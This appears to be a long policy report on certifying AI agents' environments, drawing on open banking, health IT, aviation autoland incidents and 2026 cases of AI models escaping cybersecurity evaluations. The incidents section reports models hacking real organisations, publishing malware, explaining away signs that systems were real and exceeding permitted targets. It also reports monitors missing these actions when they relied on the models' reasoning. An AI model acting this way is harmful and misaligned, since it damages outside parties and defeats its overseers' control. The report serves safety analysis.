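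The ruling concerns only a preliminary order and only the hacking laws, so it does not establish a general right to send an agent anywhere. The court also accepted that the result might differ for a more autonomous agent, or for one whose maker contacts Amazon's servers directly. An agent in its maker's data centre may therefore carry more legal risk than one on the user's laptop, even if both click the same buttons. This distinction is odd from a safety point of view, because the maker may find the agent in the data centre easier to monitor and stop.

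Amazon asked the appeals court to reconsider, but the court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case is now back in the district court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The ruling depended heavily on technical facts, so a successful challenge to them could matter a great deal.

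Amazon also began blocking Meta's new assistant, Muse, on 20 September, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Users who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions they had agreed to. Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse can't see people's passwords or payment methods.

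Other blocks work only if bots comply. Amazon listed several of OpenAI's bots in its robots.txt, a file websites use to ask bots to stay away. The file isn't legally binding and bots can ignore it, according to EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises*.

### The risk of gatekeeping

The dispute gives agent makers a reason to avoid the identity schemes that would make agents more accountable, because an agent that signs its requests is easier to block than one that looks like Chrome. Makers would have more reason to identify their agents if shops promised to accept any agent that met published requirements, such as never storing passwords and asking the user before each payment.

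Shops have reason to turn some agents away, because a shop that has prepared its site for careful agents can't keep it in that condition if it has to admit every other agent too. But a shop that sells its own assistant can also use the power to refuse agents to exclude rivals, and claim safety as the reason. Published requirements for admission would make that harder, especially if someone other than the shop decided which agents met them.

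Competing standards can also shut companies out. In 2025, Google, Visa, Mastercard, and OpenAI together with Stripe each announced a scheme for payments by agents. The schemes only partly overlap, and some can work together, but a small shoe shop may not be able to afford to integrate with several. If it picks one, it could lose customers whose agents use another. A large marketplace can support every scheme or require agents to use its own, so shops that sell through it may not get to choose.

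## What did permissioned interfaces cost in banking and health care?

European banks used to treat budgeting apps much as Amazon treats shopping agents. The apps logged in with customers' passwords and didn't identify themselves. Banks often considered this close to hacking and blocked them, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2023). The EU resolved this with a law requiring banks to let outside software in and the companies behind it to get authorisation. The United States has tried something similar in banking, but the rule is held up in court. In health care, it has long certified the software that holds patients' records.

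### From shared passwords to authorisation

Suppose a customer wants an app to add up their spending. With screen scraping, the customer gives the app their bank username and password. A program then logs in as the customer, opens the account pages and copies what it needs. It can also copy data it doesn't need, such as savings balances, and start a payment.

The EU's second Payment Services Directive, known as PSD2, has applied since 2018. It covers services that read accounts and services that start payments. Under PSD2, the app gets its data like this:

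1. The company behind the app applies to a national regulator. It submits a security policy with a detailed risk assessment, and the regulator examines how the company manages risk and supervises it afterwards.
2. The customer agrees to a particular service.
3. The app identifies itself to the bank with a digital certificate and requests the data through an API.
4. The bank sends data from the payment account and can leave out other accounts, such as savings.

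The bank must not refuse access to an authorised company that has the customer's consent. It must not require a contract or charge for access.

This is close to joint certification, because the regulator approves the company, the bank has to meet technical rules and the customer permits the job. But the regulator examines the company's security and management, not the quality of the app's decisions, so an authorised app can still give bad financial advice.

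A company authorised in one EU country can operate in the others. The Commission found that national regulators differed in what they required and how long they took to authorise a company, so a company could set up wherever the rules seemed most favourable.

Britain applied the same directive but standardised more. Its competition regulator made the nine leading banks work through a new body, the Open Banking Implementation Entity, which imposed a single API design. Banks in the rest of the EU could choose their own designs.

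### What it cost

In 2013 the Commission expected that giving third parties access would add limited costs. By 2023 it had the estimates below, most of them from *A study on the application and impact of Directive (EU) 2015/2366* (De Groen, Kiss-Gálfalvi and colleagues, 2023), which it had ordered.

| Cost | Who mainly paid | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Building the banks' interfaces | Banks | €2.2 billion, once |
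| Running them | Banks | €280 million a year |
| Maintaining products that use them | Third parties | €53 million a year |
| Solving problems with access | Third parties | €35 million |
| Keeping old connections because the new ones didn't work properly | Third parties | €140 million |
| Extra supervision | National authorities | About €30 million a year |

The €2.2 billion estimate averages about €2 million for each of 1,125 banks and banking groups, but it is very rough. The Commission acknowledges that the study had extremely limited information from the industry and made broad assumptions. Crédit Agricole reported spending €21 million, while ING reported far more than €100 million. If 22 banks spent €100 million each, they would account for the whole estimate. But banks wanted the right to charge for access, which gave them a reason to report high costs.

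Britain also spent much more than planned. The competition regulator first estimated the cost at £20 million, but it had passed £150 million by October 2021. This covered only nine banks, using a common standard within one country.

Almost 19 million people in Europe used open banking in 2021. Some were outside the EU, so EU banks had spent more than €115 per EU user on building the interfaces. That figure falls as more people sign up, but the benefits have been slow to arrive. The Commission had expected merchants to save at least €863 million by taking payments straight from bank accounts instead of cards. In June 2022, Britain had about 6 million requests for such payments, equal to 0.3% of its 2.1 billion card payments.

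### Did the interfaces work?

From March 2022, the nine British banks handled about a billion successful API calls a month, and 0.68% of calls, or nearly seven million a month, failed. If failures were independent, an agent that needed 50 calls for one job would finish without a failed call about 71% of the time. It could retry the failed calls, as long as its payment requests were idempotent.

The EU has no central statistics like these, so the evidence there consists mostly of complaints. Third parties told the Commission that banks' APIs left out data, returned error codes or were unavailable, and that banks were slow to fix faults. In the Commission's consultation, 45% of respondents thought the open banking framework had not succeeded, and 29% thought it had.

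One problem was that each bank could build a different API. Companies called aggregators began connecting to many banks and selling third parties a single connection. Access was free by law, but a third party that couldn't manage hundreds of APIs had to pay an aggregator.

Enforcement was weak too. National authorities imposed relatively few penalties for breaches of the open banking rules, and the European Banking Authority reported that supervising these technical systems takes a lot of time and specialist skill. Anyone who certifies interfaces for AI agents will need staff with similar skills.

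### The fight over fallback access

Under PSD2, a bank with an API normally has to offer a fallback as well, unless its regulator grants an exemption. The fallback is the bank's ordinary customer website, adapted so that third parties identify themselves first. After that, they scrape the screens as before.

Banks dislike paying to maintain both an API and a fallback through their website, and the fallback gives them less control over what third parties read. They also complain that some third parties use the website even when the API is available. Barclays' API handled about 200 million successful calls in November 2022, while its website had 9.7 million visits. A call usually takes less work to serve than a visit, but a website built for ordinary visitors could struggle if all the API traffic moved to it.

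Third parties have good reasons to prefer APIs. An industry group told the European Commission that an API call is about five times quicker than a fallback connection, and that the fallback costs 6 to 12 times as much to maintain. Banks also normally have to announce API changes at least three months ahead, whereas they can change their websites without warning. Many third parties still use the fallback, which the Commission's *Annexes to COM(2023)365* (2023) attribute to the poor quality of some APIs.

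In June 2023 the Commission proposed that banks no longer be required to keep a permanent fallback. Each bank would instead have to provide one dedicated interface that met more detailed requirements, with exemptions for some banks. Banks would also have to give customers a dashboard for viewing and withdrawing permissions.

The Commission considered imposing a single API standard, as Britain had, and decided it was too late. Even choosing the most popular existing design would have wasted an estimated €330 million of past work and cost banks another €390 million. Adjusting the existing APIs to meet the detailed requirements would cost banks about €190 million. A common standard would probably have been much cheaper at the start, although nobody knew then which design would work best.

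### What became safer, and what stayed outside

The clearest improvement is that customers can use an app without an unauthorised company holding their password. Banks can also tell which company is requesting data and limit what it receives. In the consultation, 78% of respondents agreed that PSD2 protected customers' login details, and 65% agreed that it made sharing payment data safe. These are opinions, many from companies with an interest in the answer, and they don't show how many thefts the rules prevented.

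An authorised company may still pass bank data, with the customer's consent, to a "fourth party" that has no authorisation, such as a lender checking whether the customer can repay a loan. The Commission has confirmed that PSD2 allows this, and 14 authorised companies provided such a service in 2022. A company with an AI agent could presumably get the data the same way, without any financial regulator examining the company or its agent.

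The interface also covers only payment accounts, and countries disagree about whether these include savings and credit card accounts. An app that needs data on the rest of a customer's finances has to get it some other way.

An interface also cannot detect that a customer has been tricked into authorising a bank transfer. Such a transfer can pass every check, like the mistaken $180 refund. The Commission estimated that this kind of fraud totalled €323 million in 2020, across all types of euro transfer.

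### The American dispute over fees

In the United States, section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, gives consumers a right to electronic data about their financial products. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) wrote the detailed rule in October 2024. It covers banks with at least $850 million in assets and some other companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data*. They must provide 24 months of transactions, along with account terms and personal account information.

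Third parties must make disclosures to the customer, follow federal data security rules and use the data only for the product the customer requested. They commit to these duties without first getting authorisation from a financial regulator, so the check is lighter than the EU's. Banks may not charge them for the data.

Banks sued on the day the CFPB adopted the rule. Under the Trump administration, the CFPB took the banks' side and called its own rule "unlawful", according to Payments Dive. Some banks then announced substantial fees for access, and fintech companies and aggregators protested. In July 2025 the CFPB told the court it would revise the rule. Morrison Foerster's *On Reconsideration* suggests that the protests may have contributed to the CFPB's decision.

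A federal court has since barred the CFPB from enforcing the rule, and the first deadline, 1 April 2026, passed without effect. Meanwhile, banks and third parties are making their own agreements on matters such as liability, data security and fees, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Open banking regulation in 2026* (2026).

Consumer Finance Monitor reported in June that the CFPB intended to let banks charge for requests after a certain number of free ones. The CFPB sent a revised proposal for White House review in August but did not publish the text. *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* (Berry, 2026) reported that experts expected either banks or fintech companies to sue, depending on the fees.

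Banks argue that secure interfaces are expensive to run and that they should be able to recover the cost. European banks add that free access gives them no incentive to offer the best possible API. The Commission replied that charging could drive smaller third parties out of business, and that banks might not spend the money on better interfaces. One compromise would let a bank charge only while its API meets published targets for availability and errors. That would reward banks for keeping their interfaces working, although a high fee could still shut out rivals.

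The size of the free allowance could matter a great deal for AI agents. Suppose, using invented figures, that each customer gets 100 free requests a month and each further request costs one cent. An app that updates once a day stays within the allowance. An agent that checks the balance every ten minutes to prevent an overdraft makes about 4,300 requests a month, which cost about $42. Its maker would have a reason to make it check less often or to go back to screen scraping.

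Scraping is still common in the United States, and a bill in Congress would protect it. The GUARD Financial Data Act would require aggregators to explain the risks and let customers opt out. Banks could not block scraping for customers who had not opted out. The EU proposal takes nearly the opposite approach and tries to make the API good enough to be the only means of access.

New York is considering its own broader law. It would cover all consumer financial products and small business accounts, ban fees, and set penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. If other states passed their own versions, a company could face different access rules in each.

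### How health record software gets its certificate

American health care, by contrast, started by certifying the system that holds the data. A federal office, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), sets the criteria. Independent bodies authorised by ONC test the software and issue certificates. Developers pay for the testing and for updating their products, and hospitals and doctors pay for the software. The federal government has also subsidised the software's adoption and tied some Medicare payments to its use, which gave hospitals a reason to buy it before other hospitals could exchange records with them.

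Certified software now supports care delivered by more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based doctors, according to MLO's *HHS finalizes rule to advance health IT interoperability and algorithm transparency*. Category III runways never became nearly as widespread.

The main standard for exchanging the data is FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources). It divides a record into standard units, such as a patient, an allergy or a prescription. An app can request a patient's prescriptions and receive a list with the drug, dose and date in predictable places. The patient logs in through the health provider's system, which gives the app a token.

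A separate federal list specifies the kinds of data the software must handle. ONC's HTI-1 rule made version 3 of the list the baseline from January 2026, according to CM Law Library Blog's *HHS “HTI-1” Final Rule Addresses Artificial Intelligence & Information Sharing* (2023).

Federal law also bans information blocking, because a good interface is of little use if its owner won't let anyone use it. Information blocking means practices likely to interfere with the access, exchange or use of electronic health information. The ban applies to developers of certified software, health information networks and health care providers, with some exceptions, such as when a request is infeasible.

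### Evidence from practice

The adoption figures count hospitals that have certified software but don't measure how often records reach the people who need them. HTI-1 was meant to fill this gap by requiring developers to report how customers use their certified products. To know whether an interface works, a regulator needs usage figures from the start, as Britain had for its nine banks.

Certification seems not to have been enough. ONC believes that some companies have misused the exceptions to the information-blocking ban to keep competitors out, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. The owner of certified software can support the right standard and still find reasons to refuse requests.

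The certificate also doesn't establish that a record is correct. If a patient stopped taking a drug in March and nobody updated the record, the software can return the old prescription in valid FHIR format. An agent that reads it would have no reason to suspect a mistake unless it asked the patient. The program certifies the record software but not the apps that patients connect to it, so those apps get much less scrutiny than their counterparts under PSD2.

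### Opening health records to AI agents

ONC's proposed HTI-5 rule, on which public comments closed in February 2026, would define "access" and "use" of health information to cover automated means, including autonomous AI systems. A hospital that refused an agent only because it was an agent could then be guilty of information blocking.

The proposal might protect more than API access. According to the National Law Review, the proposal's examples of automation include robotic process automation, which usually means software that operates screens as a person would. The proposal could therefore protect a technique similar to screen scraping in health care, while the EU tries to make screen scraping unnecessary in banking.

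HTI-5 would also make it harder to stop agents from changing records. At present, a hospital or developer can refuse certain third-party requests to write data into certified software. ONC would remove that ground for refusal, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *ASTP's HTI-5 relaxes certification criteria while tightening information blocking exceptions*, though other exceptions might still apply. Writing is riskier than reading because a wrong dose in the record can mislead every doctor who opens it later.

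At the same time, ONC wants to cut certification criteria to reduce the burden on developers. The criteria it would drop include audit reporting, multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) and safety-enhanced design, according to Mondaq's *HHS proposes rule to deregulate health IT and advance AI interoperability (HTI-5)*. It would also drop transparency requirements for AI tools in certified software, which HTI-1 introduced only two years earlier.

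ONC argues that these criteria no longer do much to help systems exchange data, and that market forces or other regulations can handle them better. Developers may well keep the features the criteria require, since hospitals have other reasons to want them. But a hospital could no longer rely on the certificate as proof that the software has them. If an agent changed a patient's dose, the hospital would need a record of which agent did it and on whose behalf, and it would have to check for itself that the software kept one.

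## What happens when the environment is not in its certified condition?

A certificate can stay valid when the condition it describes no longer holds. This is normal for a Category III runway, because the airport protects the ILS beams only in bad weather. Crews still make automatic landings at other times, for practice or because their airline prefers them. Investigators have reconstructed, almost second by second, two of these approaches that went wrong.

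### Munich: the controller didn't know

On 3 November 2011, a Boeing 777 flew from Manchester to Munich with 147 passengers. Fog had kept Munich on Category II and III procedures until about 11:00. When the 777 arrived just after noon, visibility was 2,000 metres and controllers had gone back to the shorter gaps between aircraft that they use in Category I. The captain chose an automatic landing, which the airline's manual recommended in such weather, and the crew didn't tell the controller.

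The controller had a queue of delayed departures and let a smaller airliner take off ahead of the 777. According to the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation bureau, the smaller aircraft was lower than usual when it passed in front of the localizer antenna, and it distorted the beam as the 777 crossed the start of the runway. All three of the 777's receivers picked up the same wrong signal, so nothing on board showed a fault. Ground monitors missed the disturbance because it was so brief.

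The autopilot followed the beam to the left. The captain seems to have pressed the go-around button just as the left wheels touched down. Nothing happened, because touchdown switches off the automatic go-around on that aircraft. The captain's pressure on the right rudder pedal also had no effect at first, because the autopilot was still engaged. The 777 left the runway at 123 knots, ran through the grass for about 400 metres, crossed the runway again and stopped on the far side. No one was injured.

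The aircraft and the ILS both qualified for Category III, and the pilots held the right licences, but the crew had not radioed the controller that they were making an automatic landing. Had he known, he would have held the smaller aircraft back. Restoring the protection would have taken little effort because the protected areas were still clear. The BFU wanted crews everywhere to give this notice when low-visibility procedures are not in force. An agent that relies on a protection likewise has to say so, because the people who can switch it on may not know that anyone needs it.

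### Sydney: the crew thought they knew

Giving notice is not enough by itself. On 10 September 2025, a Boeing 767 freighter from Hong Kong was approaching Sydney, and its crew had told air traffic control that they would practise an automatic landing. All three pilots believed that controllers would keep the area around the antennas clear. Two believed this because the crew had given notice, and the captain believed it because of the weather.

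They were wrong, according to *Descent below glideslope involving Boeing 767, VH-XQU near Sydney Airport* (2026), a report by the ATSB, Australia's transport accident investigator. Australian controllers must protect the area only when the cloud ceiling is at or below 600 feet or the visibility is 2,000 metres or less, and the weather that afternoon was better than that. Under the official rules, notifying a controller of a practice landing does not count as requesting protection. The tower controller should reply that the area is not protected, but the crew had not yet switched to the tower's frequency. The airline's training didn't cover when protection applies.

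Two Airbus A380s taxied past the glide path antenna. The beam dipped by about 300 feet, and the 767 began to join it too early and pitched down. The autopilot detected that the signal was unstable and stopped following it, but then held a steep descent. It alerted the crew after 15 seconds. They discussed changing to another kind of approach and left the autopilot on for another 67 seconds, during which the 767 lost nearly 1,900 feet. The aircraft levelled off about 1,000 feet below the glide path, sank a little further and then went around.

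Most of the height loss therefore came after the alert. A faster alert would have helped, but so would an autopilot that didn't let the crew carry on for so long.

The approach chart already had a permanent caution about false signals caused by aircraft near that taxiway, but a chart can't show whether an A380 is there now. Between November 2025 and March 2026 there were nine more suspected cases on the same runway, each with a large aircraft at the same holding point or just leaving it.

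### 5G: a change from outside aviation

In early 2021, American mobile phone companies won the right to transmit 5G signals at 3.7 to 3.98 gigahertz. Radio altimeters, which guide an automatic landing through its last few seconds, use 4.2 to 4.4 gigahertz. The ranges don't overlap, but manufacturers had designed many altimeters when no powerful transmitters used nearby frequencies, and strong signals outside the altimeters' band could disturb them. The telecommunications regulator had approved the change over the aviation industry's objections.

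In December 2021 the FAA prohibited landings that depend on a radio altimeter, including Category II and III landings, wherever it announced that 5G might interfere. Airlines could get an exemption by showing that their altimeters would work at a particular airport. The Boeing 787 needed extra precautions on wet or snowy runways, because interference with its altimeter could stop its engines and brakes from switching to their landing settings. Phone companies switched on their networks in January 2022 but agreed to limit transmissions near major airports while the FAA cleared altimeters model by model.

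These limits were temporary. From July 2023 the FAA barred airliners without a 5G-tolerant altimeter from the affected landings anywhere in the contiguous United States. In January 2023 it had estimated that about 820 aircraft needed a filter and 180 a new altimeter, at a total cost of up to $26 million. IATA, the airlines' trade association, estimated the cost at more than $600 million. The phone companies had paid about $81 billion for the frequencies, but airlines paid for most of the retrofits. In January 2026 the FAA proposed another round of replacements, because the government plans to sell frequencies even closer to those the altimeters use.

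No airport or airline had broken a rule. Their approvals depended on quiet neighbouring frequencies, which neither controlled. The FAA had warning, since governments sell radio frequencies in public. But a company whose refund agent depends on a supplier's billing software may get no notice when an update changes what the software accepts.

### Simulations that were connected to the internet

AI companies test a new model's hacking skills by asking it to break into an invented company on a closed network and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 of its own test runs in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from such a test and entered Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic found three cases in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems, and a fourth came to light in August.

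In all four incidents, the instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) called the first three closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. Anthropic revised this view in September after a longer investigation, concluding that the models had also behaved badly. It described reasoning biased towards carrying on and a reckless willingness to cause harm for the sake of the task.

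| Agent | What was wrong with the environment | What was wrong with the agent's conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It was open to the internet, and the instructions denied this and set no limits on targets | It published malicious software, which 15 outside systems installed, and explained away signs that they were real |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The same faults, and the invented target shared its name with a real company | It recognised that the company was real, assumed the attack was allowed and took data |
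| Internal research model | The same faults, and the model couldn't reach its intended target | It entered an unrelated company's systems, then stopped when it realised they were real |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | The same faults, and the model couldn't abort its task | It broke into outside systems |
| OpenAI's agent in Australia | It lacked the usual safeguards, and a government website had a security flaw | It broke into the website while researching medical spending |

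Other companies had similar incidents. CNN reported in August 2026 that Meta had confirmed one of its models hacked another company during testing. The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. OpenAI's case differed from Anthropic's because its environment was closed, and the models escaped through a previously unknown flaw. OpenAI was unaware of the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

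The Australian case is in one way more worrying than the others, because nobody had asked the agent to hack anything. On 19 June 2026 it tried to get unpublished data from one government health agency and failed. It then broke into a statistics website for Medicare, the public health insurance system, and retrieved both public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. The website's security was poor, but that didn't give the agent permission to break in.

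OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August. It told the Australian agency responsible on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, by emailing an address for public tips. Staff saw the message about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after OpenAI sent it. OpenAI later apologised and acknowledged that it should have done more to notify the government promptly (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). In October OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, two of which it rated critical. It had again taken months to find or disclose those two, according to Forlini (2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

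### What the environment must report

A certified environment should first measure its own condition instead of reading it from a settings page or a set of instructions. The written description of the environment in Anthropic's tests was false. A simple check could have tried to reach an outside address from the test machine and blocked the test from starting if the attempt succeeded. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to verify isolation before every evaluation, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Similarly, the refund desk could regularly request a $501 refund on a dummy account and confirm that the API rejects it.

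The faster an agent works, the more often its environment needs to be checked. If an agent takes r actions a day and a fault lasts d days before somebody finds it, the agent takes r × d actions without protection. OpenAI needed up to 54 days to record the Medicare breach. If a refund desk issuing 200 refunds a day took 54 days to discover a missing spending limit, it would issue 10,800 refunds without the limit. With a check every five minutes, it would issue fewer than one on average. Periodic checks can miss brief faults, as in Munich, where the disturbance lasted only seconds and the monitors missed it. Where brief faults can do harm, the environment has to prevent them or check for them at each action.

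The environment also has to signal to the agent when protection is off. At Sydney, the crew would have learned that protection was missing only if the right controller had told them in time. It would be safer to treat protection as off unless a recent message confirms that it is on. Before each refund, for example, the API could send the agent a signed statement that the limit is active, the log is running and a reviewer is on duty. The statement would expire after a minute, and if none arrived, the agent would not pay. Without the signature, a customer could forge a convincing statement in a ticket.

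The agent should in turn state which protections it needs, which the Munich crew did not do. The API can then refuse to start a job if it can't provide them. This would also catch the misunderstanding at Sydney, because the two sides would have to agree on the list before the job began.

Reports also have to reach the people who can act on them. ASD (2026), Australia's cyber security agency, advises organisations to use live monitoring, alerts for unauthorised behaviour, and a way to interrupt or halt an agent. If the agent can affect outsiders, the plan also needs a named contact at each organisation the agent deals with, because a warning sent to a public inbox may not be read promptly.

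### Stopping safely

Once the environment has reported a fault, the agent needs to stop in a safe state, and freezing in place isn't always safe. At Sydney, the autopilot responded to a bad signal by holding its flight path steady, which would have been sensible in level flight but was dangerous in a steep descent. A refund agent that freezes after cancelling a subscription and before paying the refund leaves the customer without a subscription or a refund. For each step, its designers have to decide whether the agent should respond to a fault by finishing the job, undoing it or passing it to staff.

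Boeing is changing the 767's software along these lines, though not in direct response to the Sydney incident. From 2027, an autopilot that has stopped following a disturbed signal will not let the aircraft descend more steeply than 3.25 degrees. If the disturbance lasts 15 seconds, the display will show that an automatic landing is unavailable. Ten seconds later, the autopilot will disconnect if the aircraft is still above 500 feet. The descent limit reduces the harm while the system waits, and the disconnection prevents the crew from leaving the autopilot in that state.

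A stop button also has to work when somebody needs it. At Munich the button stopped working at touchdown, and the pilots apparently pressed it at almost exactly that moment. The early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it failed to abort its task. Designers should therefore identify the last point at which a stop still works and check the environment again just before that point.

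### Why the agent must be able to notice and refuse

None of this helps if the environment's report is wrong. An undetected departure from the certified condition counts in full toward the bound on harm, and the agent may be the only remaining safeguard. For example, before 2021 no airport had a reason to check for 5G signals near its runways. Anthropic and its testing partner both believed that the tests were closed, so no one could warn the models.

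The models had plenty of evidence that the systems were real, but Mythos 5 rarely recognised this while pursuing its task. Anthropic showed each result that Mythos 5 had received to separate copies of the same model, without the rest of the run, and the copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the run itself, Mythos 5 clearly treated what it saw as real in about 1% of its steps.

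Anthropic then replayed parts of the run with changed evidence. At one decision point, signs that the system was real raised the share of replays in which the model acknowledged that it might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model took the harmful step in about 45% of replays either way. When a line in the results stated that the machine was live on the public internet, the model never continued by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Clear notice from the environment therefore changed the model's behavior much more than hints it had to interpret.

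The notice also worked better when it was recent. When a reminder of the permitted targets was the last thing Mythos 5 read, it stopped 90% of the time. When it had taken three steps since the reminder, it stopped only 40% of the time. This is a good reason to repeat the environment's condition with every result instead of stating it once at the start. Anthropic now also recommends writing limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because an instruction still applies if the environment turns out to be open.

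A second model can help detect a problem, but it needs different information from the first. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it relied on the model's reasoning, which treated everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the actions and results, the monitor flagged about half of them. On the refund desk, a reviewing model should get the billing records and the proposed payment but not the agent's argument for it.

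An agent can also be too quick to refuse. If any hint of trouble stops the refund agent, a customer could halt the desk by writing in a ticket that the spending limit is broken. The agent could instead respond to a doubtful claim by asking the API for a new signed statement, and stop only if the statement doesn't arrive or contradicts what the agent can see. That would delay one refund by a few seconds without holding up the rest of the queue.

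It is also hard to establish that an agent will refuse when it should. The internal research model stopped by itself, but when Anthropic replayed the moment of that decision, the model stopped only about 5.5% of the time, so the good outcome was mostly luck. In simulated tests based on the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and two newer models did so in 31% and 33%. The newer models did this only when they had correctly concluded that the test was fake, so their rates may overstate how often they would harm real systems.

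A company can avoid part of that problem by running drills on its real refund desk. It could occasionally tell the agent that protection is off when it is on, and count how often the agent stops. A failed drill would do no extra harm, because the spending limit would still be in force. Drills would test only whether the agent obeys a warning, so the company would still need other tests of whether the agent notices a fault that nobody has reported.

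## Who could certify an agent's environment, and on what evidence?

Anyone certifying the refund desk must first state which conditions the certificate covers. Self-driving car engineers call these conditions the operational design domain. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from Britain's national standards body, gives examples such as the time of day, the surroundings and road features. A maker might limit a driverless taxi to dry city streets in daylight.

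According to the University of York, the maker must then show that the vehicle operates safely within those conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. If the evidence is too weak, the maker may have to narrow the conditions. The refund agent's domain might be English-language tickets about charges less than 90 days old, handled through one version of the refund API while a reviewer is on duty. A ticket in Portuguese would be outside the domain even if the agent could read it.

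The domain can include rules as well as physical conditions. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) describes a robot that can cross a crowded hospital corridor, but the hospital bars it from doing so at certain hours. If the robot crosses during those hours, every guarantee that depended on the domain lapses.

*Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology* (2026) separates the conditions that evaluators assume from the behavior they will accept. For the refund agent, having a reviewer on duty is an assumption, and asking that reviewer before refunding $600 is acceptable behavior. A certifier has to check both, because asking for a review doesn't help if no reviewer is on duty.

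Makers often leave out conditions when they describe a system's operating environment. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Koester and colleagues (2026) warn that incomplete descriptions do not meet certifiers' needs, and propose deriving the descriptions automatically from data. This may catch conditions that engineers forgot to write down, but records from before 2021 would not have revealed the risk from 5G signals near runways.

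### What the certificate has to name

A certificate has to name the version of the agent, the version of the environment, the operator and the permitted actions. Otherwise the company could keep the certificate after moving the agent to an API with no spending limit, or after connecting the API to an agent that obeys any instruction in a ticket.

The operator matters because it employs the reviewers. Two companies could run the same agent through the same API, but one company's reviewers might read each request while the other's approve everything within two seconds. The permitted actions also matter, because tests on refunds reveal little about how well the agent changes customers' bank details.

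*Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) divides a deployment further, into the model, prompt, policy documents, tools, permissions and environment. A change to any of them may change what the agent does.

### Four proposals

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose autonomy certificates, which set the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* proposes a trust certificate for an agent within its operational envelope. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, want banks to keep a profile of each agent they deploy. Levy and Berger (2026), in *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry*, propose checks that continue as long as people use the agent.

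| Proposal | What the company submits | Who judges | When approval lapses | What the judge examines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy certificate | A working agent and a written case for its autonomy level | An outside body | When the agent's specification or environment changes | The agent, in a stated environment |
| Trust certificate | The agent and its operational envelope | An AI model, with a person deciding borderline cases | At an expiry date, or when the agent's code, its model or the formal description of the industry's rules changes | The agent, within stated limits |
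| Agent Reliability Profile | Documents and settings, then test results | The company, or an independent assessor at the highest level | After a set period or a material change | The agent and the controls around it |
| Continuous assurance | A description of the agent, its tools, its data sources and its owner | An automated auditor | When a check fails (there is no certificate) | Mostly the environment |

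**Autonomy certificates.** The five levels describe the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. With an approver, the refund agent would work alone and ask the user only when it was stuck or about to do something consequential. An observer could only watch the agent and switch it off. Feng and colleagues suggest that a government agency, a non-profit or a company could issue the certificates.

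The certifier would run private tests on the agent. An evaluator could start by giving the agent no help, add help until it reached a target success rate, and set its autonomy level by the amount of help it needed. A low level could then reflect incompetence rather than caution, because an agent that never asks for help and often fails could get one even though it acts entirely on its own. Nobody has reported a trial of this approach.

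For a trust certificate, software generates test scenarios from a formal description of an industry's rules, and an AI model marks the agent's result on each one as a pass or a fail. Agents that pass at least 95% are approved, those that pass less than 80% are blocked, and those in between need a person's approval. The tests must also cover at least 95% of the applicable rules.

The pilot study fell well short of this. It generated 1,800 scenarios for banking, insurance, healthcare and financial technology, and checked how many of 125 legal requirements they covered. Scenarios from the formal description covered 48.3%, compared with 33.1% for scenarios built around invented users. That was not significantly better than the roughly 41% covered when the model was given only the agent's role and industry. No agent in the pilot reached the 95% pass mark. The lead author founded the company behind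 the platform, and one author designed both the formal description and the checklist used to judge it.

An agent can also have a high average despite serious failures. One that fails 50 of 1,000 tests would be approved even if it paid the wrong customer in all 50. The proposed software would block unapproved agents in production but not during development, although several of the 2026 break-ins happened during tests.

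MLCommons (2025), a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks, asked experts what evaluations they would need before launching an agent that could place an order or issue a refund. Its work on finance later produced Agent Reliability Profiles as an answer. Hsu, a former head of one of the main US bank regulators, co-chairs a working group that MLCommons says includes several banks.

Each profile claims that an agent works reliably at a stated level of autonomy, in a stated domain, for stated actions and with stated controls. It also lists the actions the agent must not take. The evidence comes in three levels:

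1. Software compares the bank's policies with its actual settings, and a named owner signs the result. This can reveal, for example, that an agent with "read-only" access can change records. Nobody runs the agent.
2. The bank tests the agent in the bank's own systems.
3. An independent assessor runs the tests.

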